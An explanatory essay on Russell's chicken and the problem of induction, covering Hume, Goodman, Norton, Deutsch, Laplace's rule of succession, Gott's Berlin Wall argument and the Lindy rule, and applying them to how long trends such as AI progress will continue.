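# Russell's chicken and the extrapolation of trends: when to expect a trend to continue, stop or break

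## What does Russell's chicken show?

Russell's chicken is an example that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell used in 1912 to illustrate the problem of induction, which is the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, the chicken comes to expect food when it sees him, and one day he wrings its neck. The story, often told about a turkey instead, has since become a stock warning against extrapolation, which means projecting a trend beyond the observed period. A trend is a regular change in a measured quantity over time, such as a price that falls by a tenth each year. The warning matters most for exponential trends, in which a quantity grows by the same factor in each equal period, because a few more or fewer periods of growth change the result enormously. Many trends in computing and artificial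 intelligence are exponential.

### Habit and good reason

Russell (1912) gives the chicken one sentence in the chapter "On Induction" of *The Problems of Philosophy* and mentions it twice more in passing. In that chapter, Russell asks whether the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, which nobody doubts in practice, is reasonable or only a habit. The chicken is one of several examples showing that animals have such habits too. Others are a horse that resists being driven down a different road from the one it has often taken, and domestic animals that look for food when the person who feeds them appears.

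Russell uses the chicken to distinguish what causes an expectation from what justifies it. Repetition causes both people and chickens to expect more of the same, which is a fact of psychology. Whether the repetition gives any good ground for the expectation is a separate question, and how strongly the expectation is felt doesn't help answer it. Russell writes that "we may be in no better a position than the chicken" when we expect the sun to rise.

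The difficulty behind this goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In plain steps it runs as follows.

1. Everything anyone has observed lies in the past or the present.
2. To reach a conclusion about tomorrow, one needs a further premise: that the future will resemble the past in the relevant respect.
3. Logic cannot supply this premise. A world that runs regularly until midnight and then changes involves no contradiction.
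4. Experience cannot supply it either. Experience records only that the future has resembled the past so far, and anyone who projects that record forward has already used the premise.

Hume objected that arguments from experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, because they "are founded on the supposition of that resemblance" (quoted by Norton in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*). The objection had faded from philosophical discussion during the nineteenth century, and Norton regards Russell's popular book as its most visible revival, although the chapter never mentions Hume. Russell illustrates the circularity by considering the reply that people do have experience of the future, since every past day was once a future day and turned out much like the days before it. He answers that this is experience of "past futures", and the question concerns future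 ones. Settling for less than certainty doesn't help, because Russell asks only for a reason to think the sunrise likely, and step 4 blocks that as well. Philosophers have proposed several solutions but have not agreed on one.

Hume's argument applies to gravity as much as to the price of computer chips, so it gives no reason to trust one less than the other. It also applies to a forecaster who expects a trend to stop because earlier trends stopped, since that too is reasoning from past to future. A reason to doubt a particular trend therefore has to come from knowledge of the case rather than from Hume's argument.

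### What the chicken could have known

Russell remarks that the chicken would have done better with "more refined views" about how regular nature is. He illustrates such refinement with the rule "Unsupported bodies in air fall", which has exceptions because balloons and aeroplanes rise. The laws of motion and gravitation explain both the falling stone and the rising balloon, so the balloon is no exception to them. Russell describes science as replacing rules that have exceptions with rules that have none.

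He doesn't spell out the chicken's refined view, but following the balloon example it would be something like this: farmers feed poultry while it is profitable, and then they kill it. This rule covers both the daily feeding and the killing. The chicken could use it to forecast that it will very probably be fed tomorrow, and that it will be killed at around the age or weight at which such birds go to market. The blog post *Bertrand Russell’s chicken (and why it was not an economist)* quotes a writer on economics who proposes the same remedy, which is to ask why the farmer is feeding the chicken and what he gains from it. A chicken would struggle to answer, because it has never seen a butcher or a price list, but people who study a trend in technology usually know something about who pays for it and why.

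In the same chapter, Russell separates two doubts about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. People may expect it to rise because the laws of motion imply that the earth will keep spinning unless something interferes. One doubt is that something might interfere, such as a large body that hits the earth and stops its rotation. The other is that the laws of motion might stop holding. Only the second doubt interests Russell as a philosopher, because a collision would break no law. A forecaster is mainly concerned with the first, because nearly all trends end without breaking a law of nature, as when a farmer kills a chicken, a factory reaches the limit of a process or an investor runs out of money.

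Russell adds two cautions. First, even if a law without exceptions governs a case, nobody can be sure of having found that law rather than one that has not failed yet, so a refined view can fail too. Second, a failed expectation does not prove that the reasoning behind it was bad, because probability, he says, is always relative to data. A man who had seen a great many white swans, and knew nothing else relevant, could soundly argue that all swans were probably white, even though Australia has black ones. If he also knew that colour varies a good deal within many animal species, the probability would be different. By the same standard, the chicken may have judged well on the data it had, but it had too little data about farmers.

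### From chicken to turkey

Russell's bird is a chicken, and he mentions no feeding hour or holiday. The turkey was in print by 1982, in the second edition of the philosopher Alan Chalmers's textbook *What is this thing called Science?*. Shaw quotes that version at length in *Problems with Induction* and credits the turkey to Russell. In the third edition, Chalmers (1999) tells the story more briefly and describes it as an example "attributed to Bertrand Russell". That wording doesn't show whether Chalmers changed the chicken to a turkey himself or took the change from someone else.

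The turkey in Chalmers's version reasons more carefully than Russell's chicken. It gets food at 9 a.m. on its first morning at the farm, but it collects observations on Wednesdays and Thursdays, on warm and cold days, and in rain and dry weather before it infers that it always gets food at 9 a.m. On Christmas Eve the farmer cuts its throat instead of feeding it. Chalmers lists three conditions that people have proposed for a good inductive argument: many observations, a wide variety of circumstances, and no observation that conflicts with the conclusion. The turkey meets all three, as far as it can tell, and still goes from true premises to a false conclusion, which no logically valid argument can do.

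The turkey made its observations in different weather and on different days of the week, but neither affected its fate. The time of year did, and all of its observations came from before Christmas. To know which circumstances to vary, one already needs some idea of why the turkey is fed. A long and varied record of a trend can have the same gap, for instance if all of it comes from years of cheap credit.

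The best-known version with a turkey is by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader. In *The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain away once it has happened. In the chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, he presents Russell's illustration, then describes a turkey that people feed for a thousand days and slaughter just before Thanksgiving. He echoes Russell when he writes of the hand that feeds you and "wrings your neck".

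Taleb adds a concern with confidence and stakes. The turkey's experience is worse than useless, because each feeding makes it feel safer, and it feels safest on the eve of the slaughter, when the danger is greatest. The single failure also outweighs all the successes together. Taleb's financial parallel is the summer of 1982, when large American banks lost close to everything they had ever earned, after countries in South and Central America defaulted together on their loans. A later essay, *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), gives the turkey a statistical department that reports its safety with growing statistical significance. It also describes a friend who bought subprime loans on the grounds that thirty years of history showed the trade to be safe.

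Taleb also notes that the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Whether someone can foresee a break in a trend depends on what they know, which is close to Russell's point about swans and data.

Some of this goes too far. In a caption Taleb writes that a thousand days of history tell you "nothing about what is to happen next", yet a page earlier he allows that the turkey can learn a lot about tomorrow from yesterday, only a little less than it thinks. The milder statement is the right one. A turkey that predicts food each morning is correct on 1,000 days out of 1,001. What its record cannot give it is the frequency of the rare event. Taleb offers a rough scale for this: to estimate the rate of something that happens once in 1,000 days takes perhaps 3,000 days of data, and for something that happens once in 5,000 days it takes 15,000 or more. (Whether the bare number of feedings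 fixes any probability at all is a question with its own mathematics.)

All the versions are also invented stories with a chosen ending. A pet hen could expect breakfast every day and get it until she died of old age, but nobody tells that story. The example shows that a perfect record can end without warning to those who know only the record, but not how often records end that way. A person who cites the turkey against a particular trend has so far said only that the trend might stop.

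### Three things a trend can do

The chicken's record is flat, at one feeding a day. The trends people argue about usually rise or fall, and forecasters project their rate of change. For exponential growth, a convenient summary of the rate is the doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, its doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log *g*, so growth of 10% a year means a doubling about every 7.3 years. A price that falls by a tenth each year also changes exponentially, and halves about every 6.6 years.

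On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. A logarithmic scale turns it into a straight line because equal distances on the scale represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 is as long as the step from 512 to 1,024.

The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first roughly doubles every year. The second column gives its value if the doubling continues, and the third gives the same trend on a logarithmic scale, measured in doublings.

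| Year | Continues: doubles every year | Same trend on a log scale | Levels off: S-curve, ceiling 100 | Breaks after year 6: doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 13.9 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 39.3 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 72.1 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 91.2 | 256 |

The fourth column is an S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, which starts almost exponentially, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its value in year *t* is 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 2<sup>−*t*</sup>). In year 2 it differs from the exponential by less than 3%, but by year 10 the exponential is eleven times as high. Yearly growth rises until the curve reaches half the ceiling, a little after the middle of the seventh year. This is the inflection point, after which yearly growth falls.

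The last column contains a trend break, a lasting change in a trend's rate or direction. On a logarithmic scale, it appears as a kink between two straight lines. A single poor year followed by a return to the old line is not a break. Trends can also break upward. If the doubling time had fallen to six months in year 6 instead of rising to two years, the quantity would have been 16,384 in year 10. The chicken's trend stops completely, going from one feeding a day to none. When a trend levels off, the slowdown is instead gradual and part of the same process as the growth, as when a product sells more slowly because most households already own one.

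A forecaster can get these outcomes wrong in two ways. Someone on the S-curve who sees 13.9 in year 4 and projects six more doublings makes the chicken's error, and the resulting forecast of 890 for year 10 is nearly ten times too high. Someone on the exponential who sees 16 in year 4 and declares that growth is over will be too low by a factor of 64 by year 10. This second forecaster resembles a chicken that expects the knife every morning and is wrong a thousand times before it is right. Taleb gives a human example in *One Thousand and One Days*: after the stock market crash of October 1987, he says, half of America's traders braced for another one every October, even though the first had no precedent.

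Repeated false alarms do a chicken less harm than one wrung neck. For people, which mistake is worse depends on what they do with the forecast. A company that plans every year for the end of a trend that lasts another twenty may lose as much as one that trusts the trend a year too long. Taleb would separate how likely people think an outcome is from how much they stand to lose if they are wrong. Someone can think another year of growth very likely and still refuse to borrow against it, because after one bad year the lender may call in the debt.

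## What could justify expecting a trend to continue?

Russell held that people need some principle to get from observed cases to unobserved ones, and in *On Induction* he states the one he thinks they use. When things of sort A, such as the farmer's visits, have always come with things of sort B, such as food, each further case makes it more probable that the two will come together next time. With enough cases, this probability approaches certainty. Russell gives a parallel version for general laws, such as the law that every visit brings food. The law is less probable than its next instance, because tomorrow's visit can bring food even if a later one doesn't. For the same reason, we should be more confident that a trend will continue for another year than for another thirty.

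Russell does not claim to have proved the principle. Experience can't prove it, for the reason Hume gave, and can't refute it either, because a claim about probabilities allows for exceptions. He concludes that people must either accept it "on the ground of its intrinsic evidence" or give up justifying any expectation about the future. Elsewhere in the book he treats it as something people know independently of experience, like the laws of logic. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, a critique of this view, asks what "probability" means here. If it means strength of belief, people can tell by introspection that their confidence grows with repetition, but this has no bearing on what the farmer does. If it means how often things happen, the principle is a claim about the world, and thought alone cannot establish it.

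Even someone who accepts Russell's whole principle can't forecast with it, because it doesn't specify which A and which B to use. The chicken has found that the farmer's visits always bring food. It has found just as reliably that his visits *before Christmas Eve* bring food, but that regularity gives it no reason to expect food on Christmas Eve.

### Green, grue and trend lines

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this difficulty famous. His lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, reprinted in 1983, starts with two inferences of the same form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do. But finding that one man in the lecture room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are. Some generalisations gain support from their instances and others don't, and you can't tell which from the form of the sentence.

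His main example uses an invented word, "grue", which is defined using a future moment *t*, say the start of 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and also grue, because it was examined before *t*. By Russell's principle, this record makes it highly probable that the first emerald examined after *t* will be green, and equally probable that it will be grue, which would make it blue.

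Goodman argues that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduces a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so to them our word would be the one that mentions a date. Goodman agrees that "green" is the right word to project, but he argues that nobody had a rule that explained why, and that without one the advice to follow past regularities is empty: "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He later proposed preferring the terms that people have most often projected with success.

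For trends, the riddle can be put in numbers. Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, takes the series 1, 3, 5, 7 and gives a formula for endlessly many ways to continue it:

*f*(*n*) = (2*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) × *g*(*n*)

For the first four terms, one of the brackets is zero, so the second part is zero whatever *g* is. At the fifth term the brackets multiply to 24, so the next number is 9 if *g* is 0 there, 33 if *g* is 1, and −15 if *g* is −1. The same method works for the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8 if we replace 2*n* − 1 with 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and for longer records if we add more brackets.

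Such continuations can arise naturally. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions the lines can make is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. Six points give 31 regions instead of 32, and ten give 256 instead of 512. The same rule produces all these counts, and it happens to match doubling only for the first five.

Preferring the simplest curve rules out many odd continuations, but which curve is simplest can depend on the chart's scale. If sales rose from 100 to 120 in a year, a straight line through those figures reaches 300 after ten years on an ordinary chart and 619 on a logarithmic one. More data would help to choose between them, but with noisy figures that could take several years. Until then, the choice of scale determines the forecast, much as the choice between "green" and "grue" does.

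### What the feedings can settle

The chicken's case shows how far a past record can help. Suppose the farmer either keeps his birds for eggs and goes on feeding them, or fattens them for meat and slaughters each one on day 100. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner revises the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by multiplying the old odds by the probability of the new evidence under the first, divided by its probability under the second.

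On both hypotheses, food is certain to arrive on each of days 1 to 99, so each feeding multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 1 and leaves them unchanged. A chicken that started at even odds should give itself a 50% chance of being fed on day 100, and one that started 90% confident that it was being kept for eggs should still be 90% confident.

The feedings do settle something, though. Add a forgetful farmer who misses one day in ten at random. The probability that such a farmer would manage 99 feedings in a row is 0.9<sup>99</sup>, or about 3 in 100,000, so the record all but eliminates him. Repetition counts against any hypothesis on which a failure should probably have turned up already. In the same way, forty years of steady growth are strong evidence that the growth isn't luck, but no evidence against a ceiling that would not yet have had any effect. (If the chicken knew that slaughter was coming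 but not when, each morning would rule out one more date. Reasoning of that kind leads to the Lindy rule, which estimates how long something will last from its age.)

To work out whether it is being kept for eggs or meat, the chicken needs evidence other than its own feedings, such as the fate of older birds. Even one older bird's fate is stronger evidence about day 100 than all those feedings. Suppose a bird kept for meat has a 95% chance of disappearing around day 100, while a laying hen has a 2% chance, through illness or foxes. If the chicken starts with even odds and learns that an older bird disappeared at that age, the odds of meat are multiplied by 95 ÷ 2, which raises the probability of meat to about 98%. If the older bird is instead still alive on day 300, the odds of eggs are multiplied by 98 ÷ 5, which raises the probability of eggs to about 95%.

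This works only if the farmer keeps the older bird and the chicken for the same purpose, which raises Goodman's riddle again. Goodman notes that evidence about the conductivity of iron supports a claim about zirconium, because materials tend to be uniform in conductivity. It does not support the claim that everything on his desk conducts, even though one could easily invent a category that covers both iron and the things on the desk. A forecaster has the same problem when she chooses a reference class, the set of past cases to which she compares a new one. She needs some knowledge of farming to see that "birds of this breed on this farm" is a useful class and "birds hatched on a Tuesday" is not.

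### Licence from the facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that induction rests entirely on knowledge of this sort. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two arguments with the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. Chemists trust the first argument after measuring a few samples, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. The same isn't true of wax, because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton concludes that facts about a particular domain license every good inductive inference and that no rule licenses inferences in all domains, which he sums up as "All induction is local".

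Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and announced the crystal form of radium chloride in general. Every grain she had seen was in Paris, but she did not conclude that all radium chloride was there. Norton argues that nineteenth-century chemistry justified only the first generalization, because it had found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. What comes next in his series 1, 3, 5, 7 also depends on where the numbers come from. If they come from the right-hand pages of a book, the next is 9, but if they come from a lottery machine, it could be any ball left in the drum.

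The same series appears in Galileo's law of fall. In successive equal intervals of time, a falling body covers distances in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Galileo had no standard clock, so his unit of time was arbitrary, and the ratios came out the same whichever unit he chose. Doubling the unit, for example, gives distances of 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. Norton shows that the ratios can be the same for every unit only if the total distance grows as a fixed power of time. The first two measurements then fix the power at 2, which rules out every other continuation of the series.

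A forecaster who follows Norton names the fact that justifies a projection and then checks that fact. It might be that this farmer sells eggs, or that the buyers of a product will keep paying for better versions. Asking how sure one is of such a fact at least suggests where to look for evidence, which makes it more useful than asking how far to trust extrapolation in general.

*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, credits Thomas Kelly with the natural way to challenge him, which is to look for cases where people seem to reason well without knowing any local facts. An unlabelled chart might be such a case. If someone sees fifty years of smooth growth but doesn't know what the chart measures, it still seems reasonable for her to expect the next point to fall near the line. Norton could answer that she does know a relevant fact, that yearly figures seldom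 jump after fifty smooth years. That answer is plausible, but this fact is not very local, because it applies to charts of nearly everything.

A second worry is that the licensing facts rest on earlier inductions, which need licences too. Norton replies that tracing these reasons back is ordinary scientific work, and that nobody has shown that doing so must lead to a problem. In a later book, he adds that even if the regress never stops, his theory "fares no worse" than its rivals. That won't satisfy a sceptic, but it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer another method. In *The Facts of the Matter*, Steel (2005) makes a different criticism, that the main disputes about induction are about standards and aims, not facts. Two people might agree on all the facts about poultry and still disagree about how much evidence a chicken needs before it should expect to keep being fed.

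### The explanation comes first

The physicist David Deutsch requires more than a fact that justifies extrapolation. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he argues that the chicken could not have extrapolated from its feedings at all without first having an explanation of them. Perhaps it guessed that the farmer was fond of chickens. If it had guessed that he was fattening them for slaughter, it would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same feedings.

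Deutsch then supposes that the farmer starts to bring more food than usual. A chicken that believes the farmer is kind would find this reassuring, but one that suspects it is being fattened would conclude that it will soon be slaughtered. A trend that speeds up can be just as ambiguous. For example, a jump in sales may show that a product has found new customers, or that existing customers are stocking up before a price rise.

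Deutsch concludes from this that no successful reasoning has ever worked by extrapolating observations. He thinks people guess at explanations, criticise them, and derive forecasts from whichever explanation survives. *Book Review*, a discussion of his later book *The Beginning of Infinity*, retells an example about dates. Someone born in the twentieth century had hundreds of times seen a year number beginning with 19, but she did not expect another on 1 January 2000 because she knew how calendars work. According to a review of the same book in Physics Today, an explanation is good if it is hard to alter without spoiling it. The explanation that the farmer is kind does badly by this standard, because if he brought less food, a believer could say that he was worried about the birds' weight.

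The main objection is that calling something the best explanation does not show how strongly the evidence supports it. Norton illustrates this with cathode rays, the beams in early vacuum tubes. In 1897 J. J. Thomson found that electric and magnetic fields bent the rays just as they would bend charged particles, so the best explanation was that the rays were particles. By 1927 Davisson and Germer had scattered the rays off nickel and found the pattern that waves make, and the best explanation became that the rays were waves. In Norton's judgement, both inferences were strong because of what physicists knew about particles, fields and waves.

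A chicken with two plausible explanations is in the same position. In the comments on *the worldview of david deutsch*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that Bayes' theorem can handle any number of rival hypotheses. The reply is that Deutsch accepts the theorem and rejects only the idea that science consists of adjusting probabilities. That may be fair as a description of physics, but a chicken that has to decide tonight whether to squeeze through the fence can't wait for criticism to rule out all but one explanation, so it needs some estimate of the odds. Deutsch jokes that trillions of chickens have suffered the same disappointment, so induction itself teaches people to distrust induction. Knowing what happened to those other chickens would have helped this one estimate its odds.

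### Does an extrapolation need an explanation?

This disagreement has resurfaced in arguments over AI forecasts. Some people hold, much as Deutsch does, that a chart without a causal account is no evidence of what will happen next. They point out that nobody extrapolates consistently. If a sandwich chain's sales started at $4 billion a year and grew by 15% annually, they would exceed $1 trillion a year after four decades. Everyone rejects that forecast because they know roughly how many sandwiches people eat. People who extrapolate some trends and not others are already relying on beliefs about causes, and on this view they should state and defend those beliefs.

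Their opponents reply that causal explanations of a trend are usually incomplete. A forecaster can list the methods that drive a trend today and see where each will run out, but she can't list methods nobody has invented yet, so she will tend to predict the trend's end too early. A more general cause, such as customers who will pay for any improvement, often lies behind the particular methods and can outlast all of them. Forecasters who simply extended the trend line have sometimes been right even though the reasons they gave were wrong.

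We can test both positions against Galileo's series. He projected it without an explanation of why bodies fall, so a projection can be sound without a causal explanation, provided some fact about the case supports it. Newton later explained falling by a force, and Einstein by the curvature of space and time, but Galileo's numbers are a good approximation close to the ground under both theories.

The series fails in air, however, because a body falling through a resisting medium follows Galileo's law at first and then approaches a constant speed, as Norton mentions. The table shows how far a body falls in individual seconds, as a multiple of the distance it falls in the first second, if air resistance grows with the square of the speed.

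| Second of the fall | Galileo's series | Metal ball, top speed 200 m/s | Skydiver, top speed 55 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 3rd | 5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 5th | 9 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 10th | 19 | 17.7 | 10.5 |

Rough measurements of the metal ball over the first three seconds would fit Galileo's series perfectly. Yet the ball's figures will level off at about 41, while Galileo's rise without limit. So far this favours the people who ask for causes, because someone who knew about air resistance would know that the figures must level off, while someone who had only those three measurements could not tell.

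Knowing what will stop a trend isn't enough to predict when it will stop, though. Suppose someone knows that air resistance stops falling bodies from speeding up, and predicts after three seconds that the growth is nearly over. She is roughly right about the skydiver, whose figures level off at about 11, but badly wrong about the ball, which in the tenth second still covers 93% of the distance in Galileo's series. Air resistance limits both, but she needs their weights and sizes to predict when each will stop speeding up. Similarly, people who predict that a technology will soon stop improving have often identified a real obstacle without working out how soon it will matter.

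Technology differs from the ball in the example because engineers who run into an obstacle look for a way round it, and their employers pay them to. This is the best argument for expecting a trend to outlast the methods that now sustain it, but it is a causal argument, so it applies only while the funding lasts and there is something promising left to try. Even then, the next method may not be ready when the last one runs out. If a trend consists of many S-curves, each from a different method, the flat stretches between them could last a month or twenty years. To find out how long they have usually lasted, we have to look at what happened to other trends.

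## How long should a trend last if we know only its age?

A forecaster who can find no comparable cases still knows how long the trend has lasted. Several rules turn that number into probabilities, and people now use them in arguments about AI. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the oldest of these rules in 1814.

### Laplace's rule

Laplace imagined drawing balls at random from an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, putting each ball back before drawing the next. He asked how likely the next ball is to be black if the first *n* are all white, as Ord (2023) recounts in *The Lindy Effect*. In the chicken's case, the farmer brings food each morning with the same probability *p*, which the chicken doesn't know. Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first draw.

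For a given *p*, the probability of *n* feedings in a row is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The average of *p*<sup>*n*</sup> over all values from 0 to 1 is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). Before its first morning, then, the chicken should give one feeding a probability of 1/2, two in a row 1/3, and a hundred in a row 1/101. The chance of one more feeding after *n* is the probability of *n* + 1 in a row divided by the probability of *n* in a row:

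1/(*n* + 2) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After 100 feedings, the chicken's next feeding has a probability of 101/102, or about 99%. But the probability of 100 more in a row, which would double the run, is (1/201) ÷ (1/101) = 101/201, or about 50%.

Each feeding is evidence against the less reliable farmers, as it was against the forgetful one. But Laplace considers only farmers whose chance of feeding the chicken is the same every day, so his rule gives no weight to a farmer who kills it on day 100.

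Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* reports that he assumed 5,000 years of sunrises and put the odds of another the next day at about 1.8 million to one. It objects that people who know why the sun rises have no reason to treat every value of *p* as equally likely. Even in Laplace's day, "always" deserved more weight than "73% of the time".

The rule also gives an event a 50% chance of happening on the very first trial, so *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that it usually overstates the chance of things that have never happened. The paper recommends choosing the first probability from comparable cases or common sense. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 forecast of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking), which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. In the version he mostly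 used, if the first trial has probability *q*, the chance on the next trial after *n* without the event is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1/*q*). After 100 feedings, a chicken that started with *q* = 1/1,000 for a missed breakfast puts the chance at 1 in 1,100, while Laplace's chicken, which started with *q* = 1/2, puts it at 1 in 102.

### Days, hours and decades

Laplace's rule counts trials, but a trend doesn't come divided into trials, so the rule's answer depends on how long we take a trial to be. If a trial is a day, the chicken's chance of surviving its first day is 1/2. If a trial is an hour, it has to survive 24 in a row, and the chance is 1/25. Once it has survived that day, its chance of surviving another is 2/3 counted in days and 25/49, or 51%, counted in hours.

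The choice of unit matters less when the record is long. After 100 days, the chance of 100 more is 50.2% if we count in days and 50.01% if we count in hours. But treating the whole hundred days as a single trial still gives 2/3.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, trace the disagreement to the starting assumption. To call every daily survival rate equally likely is to make a different claim from calling every hourly rate equally likely. They suggest cutting time into ever smaller pieces. If a process has survived *N* pieces over an age *t*, a further time *x* contains *N* × *x*/*t* pieces, and Laplace's rule gives a survival probability of

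(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + *N* × *x*/*t* + 1)

As *N* grows, this approaches *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*), which doesn't depend on the unit of time. A chicken aged 100 days has a 100/101 chance of living another day and a 1/2 chance of living another 100 days.

The formula can also account for earlier breaks. If a forecaster has watched a quantity over a fixed period *t* and seen *S* breaks, the probability of none in the next *x* is (*t*/(*t* + *x*))<sup>*S*+1</sup>. With a sixty-year record, the chance of ten more years without a break is 86% if there have been no breaks and 63% if there have been two. Sevilla and Erdil advise against the formula when the forecast period is much longer than the record, or when background knowledge suggests that the event takes a long time to arrive.

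### A visit to the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in a different way. He later recalled visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would stand. He was in Europe on holiday, and his visit wasn't tied to any particular stage in the Wall's history, so he assumed he was seeing it at a random moment in its existence.

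On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that between a quarter and three quarters of the Wall's life had passed. If a quarter had passed, its future would be three times as long as its past, and if three quarters had passed, a third as long. Gott told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

Gott (1993) published the argument with the 95% level that scientists more often use. There is a 95% chance that between 1/40 and 39/40 of a process's life has passed, so its future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a chicken aged 100 days, this gives a remaining life of between two and a half days and almost eleven years. More generally, a process of age *t* lasts at least *x* longer if no more than *t*/(*t* + *x*) of its life has passed. At a random moment, the probability of that is also *t*/(*t* + *x*).

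Gott tested the interval on the 44 plays and musicals open in New York on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their predicted limits. He also followed the 313 heads of state and government then in power. If none of those still in office stays past the age of 100, about 94% of the 313 will have left within their predicted limits.

These successes are less impressive than they sound, because the upper end of each interval is 1,521 times the lower end. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) looked instead at the high probabilities the rule gives to long runs. When the musical *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68 years, but it closed 285 days later.

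Gott accepts that better information gives narrower forecasts. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007), he calculates three 95% intervals for how much longer Bill Clinton would be president, starting from the day the 1993 paper appeared, when Clinton had been in office for 127 days. Age alone gives 3 to 4,953 more days. The terms of earlier presidents give 72 to 4,295, and adding election dates and the two-term limit gives 226 to 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared.

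### Two versions of the Lindy rule

Under the best-known rule of this kind, the Lindy rule, something of unknown lifespan should last about as long again as it already has. In Taleb's example, a book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print for another forty. The rule is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where, according to a 1964 article, people discussed how long comedians' careers would last. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned the anecdote into a law in 1982, and Taleb popularised it thirty years later.

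"About as long" hides a choice between the median and the mean, as Ord points out. Suppose that something of age *t* lasts at least *x* longer with probability

(*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*))<sup>*a*</sup>

Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. With *a* = 1 it is Gott's formula, and the *median* further life always equals the age, so half of all such things will last at least as long again. The *mean* further life always equals the age only when *a* = 2, so no single value of *a* makes both the median and the mean equal the age.

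Under this formula, the older something is, the less likely it is to end in the next year. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, contrasts this with radioactive atoms, whose risk of decay never changes, and with people, whose risk of death rises with age. Taleb attributes the falling risk to some things growing sturdier under stress, but Ord shows that our estimate of the risk can fall even if they don't. If you watch an atom of an unknown radioactive isotope and it doesn't decay, its risk stays the same, but you learn that it probably belongs to a long-lived isotope, so your estimate of its remaining life goes up. Likewise, a trend's long record may show that its causes were robust all along.

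### Seven years of AI progress

In May 2026, Scott Alexander applied the Lindy rule to AI progress in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was answering people who dismiss charts of AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agrees, but replies that this doesn't establish when the change will happen, and he mentions forecasters who kept expecting solar power and falling birth rates to level off too soon. He wants people to forecast from their understanding of a process where they have one, and proposes the Lindy rule as the default where they don't.

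Alexander takes 2019 as the start of the present era of AI progress, which makes the trend seven years old. He concludes that it should continue "on average, another seven years" and that, assuming a Pareto distribution, it has a 22% chance of ending within the next two years. The table shows a check of both figures for a seven-year-old trend.

| Exponent *a* | Median further life | Mean further life | Ends within 2 years | Lasts over 20 more years |
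|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 21 years | infinite | 12% | 51% |
| 1 | 7 years | infinite | 22% | 26% |
| 2 | 2.9 years | 7 years | 40% | 7% |

His 22% and his mean of seven years come from different distributions. The 22% requires *a* = 1, where the mean is infinite, while a mean of seven years requires *a* = 2, where the chance of an end within two years is 40%. He probably meant the median, the word he uses elsewhere in the essay when he explains the rule with a geyser. In that case the 22% is correct and "on average" is a slip.

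The mean is infinite because a trend has a small chance of lasting an enormously long time. If every trend had to stop by the age of 100, a trend aged seven would last another 19 years on average. If the cut-off were 1,000 years, the average would be 35. Since nobody knows the cut-off, a forecaster who uses *a* = 1 should quote the median or the chance of lasting a given number of years.

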